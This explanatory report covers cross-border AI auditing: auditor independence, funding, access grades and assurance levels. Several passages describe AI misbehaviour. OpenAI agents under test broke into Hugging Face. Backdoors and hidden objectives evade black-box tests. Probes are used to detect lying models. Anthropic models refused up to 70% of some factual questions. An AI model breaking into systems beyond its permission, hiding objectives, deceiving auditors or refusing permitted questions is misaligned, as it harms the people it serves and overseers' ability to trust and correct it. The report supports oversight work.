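# International Cooperation on AI Auditing and Safety Testing

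## What is an AI audit, and why does it matter which country it was done in?

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, against stated claims, rules or standards. The auditor then reports a conclusion. Financial accounting and workplace safety have had audits for far longer, for much the same reason: people who rely on a company's books or machinery usually cannot inspect them. AI auditing is a young field of research. *Auditing large language models* (2023), by Mökander and colleagues, traces it to *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues. Regulators, consultancies, universities and campaign groups have since taken it up, for different purposes and with different methods.

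AI products cross borders more easily than the checks on them do. A few countries build the most capable models, and nearly every country uses them. Suppose a company in California trains a large language model, and a software firm in Munich uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, which it sells to German employers. One employer also uses the tool to screen applicants for its office in Nairobi. When an applicant there gets a low score, authorities in all three countries might reasonably ask whether anyone has checked the tool. The answer depends on what they mean by "checked".

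### The vocabulary of checking

An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that lets testers compare systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, and then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Testers who send 500 dangerous requests to the Californian model and count the refusals are running an evaluation. An auditor would use those counts, along with internal documents and interviews, to decide whether the company's public statement about its safeguards is true.

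Red-teaming is a search for flaws by people who act as attackers would. The definition in a 2023 US executive order, reproduced in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), adds that red teams often work with the developer in a controlled setting. OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule flaws out, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

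The remaining terms come from product regulation. Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether a product, process, organisation or person meets set requirements. It includes testing, inspection and certification. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies, notes that it can end in a negative finding. Certification is a written statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets the requirements. Accreditation is confirmation by an authoritative body that a laboratory, auditor or certifier is competent to do its work.

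| Activity | What it is meant to establish | Who does it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What the model can do or tends to do | The Californian developer, an outside testing group or a government institute |
| Red-teaming | Whether a determined attacker can find flaws | The developer's own red team and outside experts |
| Audit | Whether a claim is true or a company or system meets a standard | An auditing firm that examines the developer, its model or the Munich firm's tool |
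| Conformity assessment | Whether the tool meets set requirements | The Munich firm itself |
| Certification | That an outside body vouches for the tool or the firm | An accredited certifier |
| Accreditation | That the certifier is competent | DAkkS, the German accreditation body |

No Kenyan organisation appears in the right-hand column. A Kenyan regulator or university could do most of this work, but for now an applicant in Nairobi would mostly depend on work done in California and Germany.

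The meaning of "audit" varies, which can mislead anyone reading a foreign report. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, counts a company's review of itself as an audit. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for checks of the technology and uses "assurance" for a combined check of technology and process. Two documents called audits may therefore describe quite different amounts of work.

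### Who checks

In a first-party check, the maker tests its own system, as when the Munich firm tests its tool. In a second-party check, a customer tests the system. The German employer, for example, might run the tool on last year's applications before paying for it. In a third-party check, the tester neither makes nor buys the system. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of DAkkS, makes the same distinctions and adds that under the international standards only an accredited third party may certify.

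Mökander and colleagues describe a trade-off between internal and external auditing. Internal auditors see more and can influence the design while it is still changing, but they may collude with the colleagues they examine, and managers can ignore advice that threatens the business. External auditors are more credible to the public but often see too little. Even so, Brundage and colleagues report that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. The developers' own checks had missed these problems, though it is unclear how many others the government testers missed.

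A first-party check can still carry legal weight. Kuch and Kirmes explain that Article 43 of the EU's AI Act provides two routes for high-risk systems. Either the provider declares conformity itself, or a notified body (an assessment organisation that an EU state has designated) assesses the system. The route depends on the kind of system, and a tool that ranks job applicants takes the first. A manager in Nairobi who hears that a tool complies with EU law therefore cannot infer from that alone that an outsider has assessed it.

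### What they check

An audit in this example could examine the hiring tool, the model it is built on, or the company that trained the model. A good result for one does not mean the others would also do well.

A hiring tool is a deployed algorithmic system with a defined job, and it affects a known group of people. An auditor can therefore ask fairly precise questions, such as whether it ranks women below equally qualified men. New York City's Local Law 144 already requires independent audits when companies use AI to inform employment decisions. A general-purpose model has no defined job. Auditors can examine its design, training data and benchmark results, and can warn the firms that build on it about its limits. But they cannot foresee every use, so a model audit cannot establish that the model is acceptable for all of them. An audit of the whole company covers what model tests cannot show,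 including how the company develops and releases systems, who is responsible for each decision, what its incentives are, and how well it protects the model from theft. Brundage and colleagues insist on auditing the whole company because a model can do harm even if the company only uses it internally. They call judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error".

*Auditing large language models* proposes audits of all three layers, with each informing the others. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on somebody else's frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too. For the Munich firm, this means that a German auditor cannot complete the audit within Germany.

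The objects of an audit are easiest to confuse when a certificate is involved. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and companies can be certified against it. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) stresses that such a certificate does not establish that a product complies with the AI Act. Kuch and Kirmes nevertheless rate these certificates highly. Because scientists have not yet settled how to measure bias or robustness in complex neural networks, or what score would be good enough, Kuch and Kirmes see certification of the management system as the only basis for trust at present. That is a fair account of what certifiers can defend, but it offers little to the applicant in Nairobi, since a firm with orderly procedures can still sell a tool that misreads Kenyan CVs.

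### Why the border matters

The most familiar problem is repeated testing. If the American, German and Kenyan authorities each demand their own test of the same product, the maker pays three times and may learn little from the second and third. Kuch and Kirmes describe sparing companies this expense as a main purpose of accreditation in world trade, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) expects certification to bring the same saving to AI. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference, in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), also points out that one model may receive different verdicts when testers use different risk categories, benchmarks or red-team tasks. Repeating the same test only because the first was done abroad is wasteful, but some repetition is worth paying for because a second examiner with different methods may find what the first one missed.

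Many countries, however, have too little testing. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 40% had reasonably stable capacity for red-teaming and safety auditing. The worldwide share is probably lower, because 13 of the 24 were high-income countries, which scored better overall, and only three were lower-middle or low-income. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) searched Latin America, the Caribbean, Africa, and south and south-east Asia for published second- or third-party checks on AI systems in use. They found fewer than twenty in ten years, and not one fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa. The United Kingdom alone had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, whose organisation, Eticas, sells audits, attribute the gap more to money than to skill. They argue that auditors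 appear where somebody requires an audit and pays for it, which hardly anyone does in these regions.

People have not waited for AI to be tested before using it. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that 16.2% of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI between April and June 2026, compared with 28.8% in the Global North. Kenya can rely only partly on American test results. The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* (2026), by the UN's scientific panel on AI, found large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, and safeguards that users can bypass more easily in some of them. A sound American test in English may therefore not show how the model handles an application in Swahili. The panel proposes that countries develop test sets with native speakers. Kenya belongs to the Network, the group of government institutes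 that test models together, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard object that these institutes study frontier models and have no mandate to follow up systems already in use, which would include a hiring tool.

Harms spread across borders with the products. A flaw in the Californian model reaches the Munich tool and then the Nairobi applicants, even though no one in Germany or Kenya made a mistake. The World Internet Conference gives other examples, including deepfake fraud and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), which spread between systems too fast for one country to follow. Fixing the underlying model also improves every product that relies on it, so Kenya benefits from a good audit in California, even if no Kenyan took part, and is harmed by a careless one.

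A company that can pick its auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one, and across borders it can pick a lenient country as well. Governments that compete for AI industry may tolerate this. Brundage and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom" in which nations cut corners on safety to keep up with each other, and note that if only some companies accept audits, the careful ones carry a burden that their rivals avoid. Cooperation could make this worse. If Germany accepted every foreign audit without conditions, the developer would need to satisfy only the most lenient auditor in any country. Accepting foreign audits therefore makes sense only if they meet some common minimum standard.

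Brundage and colleagues also argue for cooperation between rival states. Governments that distrust each other are unlikely to open their laboratories to each other's inspectors, but they might admit an independent auditor who can confirm that both sides are keeping the same commitments. The argument is based on an analogy with arms-control inspections, and it is uncertain whether it would hold for AI.

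### Four degrees of cooperation

Countries can cooperate on audits in four ways, from weakest to strongest: sharing methods, testing jointly, accepting foreign evidence and accepting foreign conclusions.

When countries share methods, an American institute might give its Kenyan counterpart the test questions and scoring rules, and the Kenyans would run the test themselves. They would still need staff, computing power and access to the model. In joint testing, institutes from several countries test the same model with a shared method and compare results, so each learns how much its results depend on how it runs the test. Neither arrangement requires an institute to rely on another's results.

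An authority can accept the evidence from a foreign audit without accepting its conclusions. A German authority that does this takes an American laboratory's measurements as sound, then decides for itself whether they are good enough under German and EU rules. It has to trust that the laboratory was competent and honest. An authority that accepts the conclusions too also adopts the foreign auditor's judgement, including its view of how much risk is tolerable. It also needs to know the assurance level, which is the stated degree of confidence in the conclusion. Moving from accepting evidence to accepting conclusions is a large step, because two countries could agree on every measurement and still disagree about what error rate is acceptable for a hiring tool.

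Mutual recognition means that two or more jurisdictions agree to accept each other's evidence or conclusions. If the agreement covers test results, German officials use the American figures but reach their own decision. If it covers the auditor's competence, Germany lets an American body assess products against European rules and treats its findings like those of a German assessor. If it covers final approval, a product that has passed under American rules can be sold in Germany without further assessment. Other industries have such agreements. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* argues that before AI can have them, the international accreditation networks, IAF and ILAC, would have to extend their work to AI.

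Weaker forms of cooperation are more common. More than half of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies, aligning standards and sharing evaluation protocols. Fewer than 30% had them for mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. That figure combines three things, so it does not measure how many countries recognise foreign certificates, let alone foreign AI audits. The Conference advises countries to start by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and to make their evidence comparable gradually.

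## What makes an auditor independent?

Even a third-party auditor may depend on the developer for income, access to the next model and its employees' next jobs. A German official reading an American audit cannot see this dependence in the test results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings without undue influence. That influence may come from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and money. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time.

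The closest thing to a shared standard is AEF-1, a list of minimum operating conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The Forum is an association of evaluation organisations whose eight founding members are all American or British. Under AEF-1, evaluators should have adequate access, computing power and time, and should control the scope and methods of the evaluation and how its results are presented. Brundage and colleagues note that it also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, and that their pay should not depend on the result. AEF-1 is voluntary, and evaluators wrote it for themselves.

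### Who chooses and who pays

When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor knows it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. This gives the auditor a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

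Even under a rule against paying by result, an auditor may believe that future work, or access to the next model, depends on a favourable finding. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want auditors to avoid relying heavily on any single client. Other fields typically limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. This may be unworkable in frontier AI because there are so few developers. An auditor that did no other work would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to be higher, or that auditors could earn more from other work. A higher limit would permit some of the dependence it is meant to prevent, so other work seems the better answer, provided that the auditor does not do it for the companies it audits.

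The best evidence that such arrangements change what auditors report comes from industrial pollution in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system. These plants received a randomly assigned auditor, a central pool paid that auditor a fixed fee, and technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

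Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings sat just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a polluting plant as compliant. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

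Because the experiment changed several things together, it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or back-checks mattered most. Its auditors also measured a quantity that had a legal limit and that a second team could measure again. AI testers often disagree about what to measure and how much is too much, and the developer may change the model before a second team can test it. AI auditors probably have the same incentive to please a paying client, but it would be harder to catch those who give in to it.

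Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar structure for AI. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a pool, and a separate administrator would select evaluators, assign them and pay them as they completed agreed stages of the work. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward favourable ones. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluation organisations, which would presumably gain business. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also favours a common fund, but one started by the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association. No company would then pay its auditor directly, but the companies together could still let the money run out. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, has the same weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the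 board, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to add more.

Brundage and colleagues see promise in having regulators or insurers pay auditors, since an insurer loses money when an audit misses a serious risk, but they do not recommend any one payment model. Legislators have moved more slowly on how auditors are paid than on audits themselves. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits by "financially independent" auditors, but Kalkar and colleagues' comparison of American laws lists no authority that decides who qualifies. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets a state agency designate independent verification organisations but does not require developers to use them.

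### Who sets the scope and who may publish

An auditor with secure funding can still produce a misleading report if the company decides what the auditor examines. A developer might ask for a test of one model's resistance to misuse, pass it, and leave its internal use of a more capable model unexamined. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria for success, and to widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected. They also recommend writing down the questions and criteria before the results are known, so that neither side can choose a convenient standard afterwards. Kalkar and colleagues would accept "insufficient evidence" as a proper audit outcome, so that a company gains nothing by withholding documents.

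Companies need some right of reply, because auditors make mistakes and some details could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors at fixed points and would record its objections. The board would receive the full report, and the company could publish a summary once the auditor had attested that it was fair. The attestation protects the auditor from misquotation, but outsiders still learn only what the summary contains. A company can also exert control well before publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on evaluators who work inside a developer's offices, warns that a developer with too much control over their access, notes or records can undermine the assessment or its credibility.

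In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, they also said evaluators could publish without editorial control by the companies, except for limited redaction of sensitive or legally privileged material. Kalkar and colleagues describe tension over publication within weeks of these promises. They also find Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" too vague, and it does leave open who decides what is enough.

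Dependence on equipment is easier to overlook. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access were at most partially independent. The same reasoning applies to a well-funded American auditor that runs its tests on credits from the developer. If the developer can withdraw the credits, the auditor may hesitate to choose a test that would embarrass the developer.

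### Shares, consulting and the next job

An auditor who owns shares in a developer loses money if a bad report lowers the company's value. AEF-1, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, bars people from evaluating a company in which they or their immediate family hold direct equity. Brundage and colleagues would forbid such holdings only for lead auditors and let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them, because many of the few qualified people have worked at frontier companies and cannot quickly sell shares in a private firm. Index funds complicate such rules, because an auditor who invests in one may own a small part of a listed AI company without having chosen to.

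Selling other services creates a similar conflict. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred financial auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would apply the same rule to AI, so that an evaluator could not find a fault and then charge for advice on repairing it.

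Job changes are harder to regulate. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that AI companies have hired people away from the organisations that review them by offering more cash and equity. An evaluator who hopes for such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Brundage and colleagues favour cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, however, they would let a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that rotating evaluators can reduce the familiarity that develops over repeated visits.

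These moves are routine because the field is small. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) advises California on implementing a law under which government bodies check frontier companies' claims. By publication, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another had moved to the state's emergency services office, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and government needs people who understand the companies. But rules about shares and fees do not cover friendships or shared assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, that evaluators and company staff often belong to the same social circles and think alike about AI risk, which could leave whole categories of harm unexamined.

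### What compulsory audits have shown

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor must not have helped build, use or distribute the tool, and must not have a direct financial interest in the employer or vendor. However, the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor. Specialist firms that have done these audits, such as DCI Consulting, BABL AI and Holistic AI, mainly calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 20% of women and 25% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

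For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for these audits at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The researchers could not determine how many employers had broken the law, because each employer largely decides for itself whether its tool is covered. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may believe its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, but they are weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because an employer with a bad result has an incentive to conclude that the law does not apply to it.

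The auditors also could not conclude much about the tools they did examine. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, and an impact ratio does not show whether a high score predicts good work. The rules sometimes allow an employer to rely on data pooled from other employers, so the figures may not describe its own applicants. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible city agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

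The EU's Digital Services Act applies stronger conditions to the largest online platforms and search engines. They must pay for a yearly audit of how they meet their duties, including the duty to assess risks from their recommendation algorithms. An auditor may not accept a fee that depends on the result, have sold the platform related services in the previous year, or audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, but the platform still chooses its auditor. Large accounting firms such as Deloitte, EY and KPMG wrote most of the first reports, published in late 2024, while the consultancy FTI audited X and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia.

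Although the platforms paid them, these auditors did report failures to meet particular duties, so the audits were not just a formality. But they were cautious on the hardest questions, and some gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. The law also has no agreed measure of how much a platform must reduce a risk to society, so auditors tended to check whether the platform had followed a reasonable process. Meeting every rule about fees and shares does not ensure that a firm can determine whether an algorithm harms people.

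### Frontier companies in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, then investigated on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days on site over three visits. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

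METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended or what remedies the company planned. OpenAI also controlled the evidence. It first supplied about 285 records of agents' activity, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI provided a broader one of about 1,200. METR traced a random sample of the agents' messages back to these records and estimated that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check gave METR a reason beyond OpenAI's word to trust the data, but METR could do it only because OpenAI invited the investigators back.

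OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although METR's private report had contained more than a hundred. METR kept one important protection, a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where noted. METR also admitted that it depends on good relations with companies, and that fear of discouraging future invitations had affected its judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

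The investigators also relied on OpenAI for analysis. They had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but could not rule it out. Rules about fees and shares do not cover this kind of dependence, which will probably become common as the records of AI agents grow beyond what people can read. Using a different company's model, at least to check a sample, would reduce the dependence.

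The report was highly critical of the agents' behaviour, which suggests that the terms did not suppress bad news. However, they kept METR from judging whether OpenAI had since made itself safe, which is what a foreign regulator would most want to know. In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the LessWrong forum, one commenter blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The commenter also suggested that legislators might need to make such investigations compulsory after severe incidents.

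Outside investigators also need employees who will talk to them, and METR spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The public accounts do not settle who is right. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator are likely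 to say less, so an audit agreement should specify in advance what they may share and protect those who keep to it.

Rival developers could also test each other. They have expertise and equipment that other auditors lack, and neither depends on the other for fees. Anthropic and OpenAI tried this in mid-2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models behaved as well as its own models or better, even though this finding favored a competitor. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, giving fewer wrong answers but also fewer useful ones.

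The exercise was a valuable source of new tests, but cross-testing can only supplement an outside auditor. It would fail most of the conditions above as an audit, because each company gains from the other's embarrassment and can expect retaliation if it is too harsh. Both may also prefer not to draw attention to a weakness they share. Nor does cross-testing let a company see its rival's internal records, which competition law and trade secrecy would make difficult to open.

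### Are government auditors more independent?

Government institutes do not need developers' fees, and a developer cannot threaten to replace them with another auditor. The UK and US institutes have found problems that developers missed. But where testing is voluntary, institutes must stay on good terms with developers, as METR must. Their employees can also leave to work for those developers. Institutes also answer to ministers, who may want to attract AI investment or avoid a quarrel with a large employer.

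In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center's tasks included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That September, the Center published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones, and the Commerce Secretary used it to argue against relying on foreign AI. The measurements may well be sound, but an official in Beijing or Nairobi would have good reason to want someone else to repeat them, just as an American would if a Chinese ministry had tested GPT-5.

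Secrecy makes such doubts harder to resolve. The Council on Foreign Relations complains that the White House has disclosed so little about its voluntary process for testing advanced models for cyber risks that Congress, allies and the companies struggle to judge its rigour or fairness. Government auditors have the advantage of not depending on fees, and they may be the only suitable auditors for tests that need classified information. When audits cross borders, though, using a government auditor replaces one conflict of interest with another, which a cooling-off period cannot remove.

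### Who inspects the auditor

Supporters of private auditing reply that a public body can supervise private auditors, as happens in American finance. After scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that sets standards for auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a US financial regulator, oversees the board. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through compulsory fees, which they cannot withhold if they dislike an inspection.

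Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body would review a random selection of audits, along with those that had the highest stakes or had drawn credible complaints. It could order new tests at the auditor's expense, and an auditor that failed repeatedly would receive no new work. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) goes further, proposing that, in the EU, the supervising body check evaluations by the European Commission's own AI Office as well as those by companies and private evaluators. That would answer part of the objection to government auditors.

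The American record supports inspecting auditors, but it also shows that inspection does not prevent all failures. In its 2023 inspections, more than twenty years after Enron, the PCAOB found that 46% of the audits it reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The figure fell to 39% the next year. The share among all audits is probably lower because the board picks many risky ones, but without inspections investors would not know about any of these failures. The PCAOB has also had problems with employees moving to the firms it inspects. The accounting firm KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this in 2019.

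An oversight board for AI would face the same pressures from a smaller industry with fewer experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that no single source should provide most of the board's funding, that people from outside AI and auditing should have significant representation on it, and that several governments should have the power to appoint and remove its members. The role for several governments matters most to a country that builds no frontier models, because a purely American board would leave it trusting American inspectors instead of American auditors. They also propose that a second auditor should sometimes repeat an audit with the same access as the first. This proposal is the closest to the back-checks in Gujarat, and it would require developers to give access to their systems twice.

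## How much must an auditor see, and what can it then conclude?

Even an independent auditor can find only what the developer lets it examine. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three grades. With black-box access, a tester sends requests to the model and reads the answers, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it computes for each possible next word, and its activations, the intermediate numbers its layers produce on the way to an answer. The tester may also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on the tester's own data. White-box access covers all the internals, including the weights, which are the billions of numbers the model learned in training.

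Other researchers use these words differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for access to a system's logs, prompts and settings but not the model's internals. The Munich firm probably has that kind of access to its own hiring tool, but Charnock and colleagues would call its access to the Californian model black-box. Brundage and colleagues include word probabilities in black-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box. A report meant for foreign readers should therefore list what the auditor could access as well as give the label.

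### What deeper access to the model adds

Charnock and colleagues describe two practical drawbacks of testing a model through the ordinary product. The product's filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and limits on requests can stop testers from collecting enough answers for statistically reliable results. A developer could fix both by switching off the filters and raising the limit, without revealing any of the model's internals. Backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, are a harder problem. Black-box methods often miss them because a tester would have to find the trigger by chance.

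Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared the value of deeper access with that of more data and more computing power in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied how deeply each probe could access the model, how many queries it could use and how large it was.

In one task, the probes estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, which is close to what New York's hiring audits measure. The models were 1,650 small classifiers. For the larger probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the models' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor can estimate the gap from the model's outputs if it collects enough of them.

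The results were very different when Goyal and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer. When the auditor asked for the model's response to one input, the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The score was the chance that a probe would rate a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's final prediction stayed at about 0.5, however much data or computing power they had. Giving probes access to all the model's internals raised the average to about 0.7.

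The last task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to a single internal layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe given that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 of a probe given 3,000 transcripts and no internals. However, probes that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie in their training data averaged only 0.67 on new kinds, and more access sometimes made them worse.

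The first two tasks used tiny models, the third used lies from a benchmark, and none of them tested dangerous abilities. A better auditing method might also reveal more with the same access. Still, the results suggest that an auditor of the Munich hiring tool needs thousands of test applications more than the weights, whereas an auditor who suspects deception needs access to the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier "auditing game", in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective and a team without them did not.

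### What the company's records and staff add

Even with white-box access to a model, auditors cannot tell whether the company follows its own rules. To check this, Brundage and colleagues would give auditors release checklists, records of decisions and past incidents, and safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe). Auditors can also interview staff to learn whether people follow the written procedure when a launch is late. They can use training and testing logs to check whether the company ran its tests as described and whether it reported only the flattering results.

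Computing records can help auditors find out whether a company has a model it has not mentioned, which no test of a known model can show. Training a large model takes a lot of computing time, so if auditors can account for nearly all the time on the company's machines, they can put an upper limit on the size of any hidden model. This accounting is technically difficult, so in a short audit they would mostly have to take the company's word.

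### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust. The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for levels 2 to 4 depended on companies and funders investing in the necessary methods.

| Level | Duration | Access | Who audits | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
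|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; computing records; staff in several departments | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
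| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Several accredited auditors, whose work an oversight body can inspect | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and inspections of hardware and buildings | Accredited lead auditors and subcontractors, probably with governments | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

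Suppose the Californian developer claims that version 4.1 of its model cannot give substantial help with a novel cyberattack. (Few people would believe this of the most capable models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so assume that 4.1 is a weaker one.)

At level 1, the auditors run their own private tests for dangerous abilities, do some red-teaming and read what the developer gives them. They would probably notice if the model wrote working attack code in standard tests, or if a promised safeguard plainly failed. They could easily miss an ability that only skilled prompting brings out, and they would not catch deliberate concealment. They could sign a statement such as "In three weeks of testing version 4.1, with its filters on and off, we saw no reliable help with novel cyberattacks." This is a much weaker claim than the developer's, because it means only that a short search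 found nothing.

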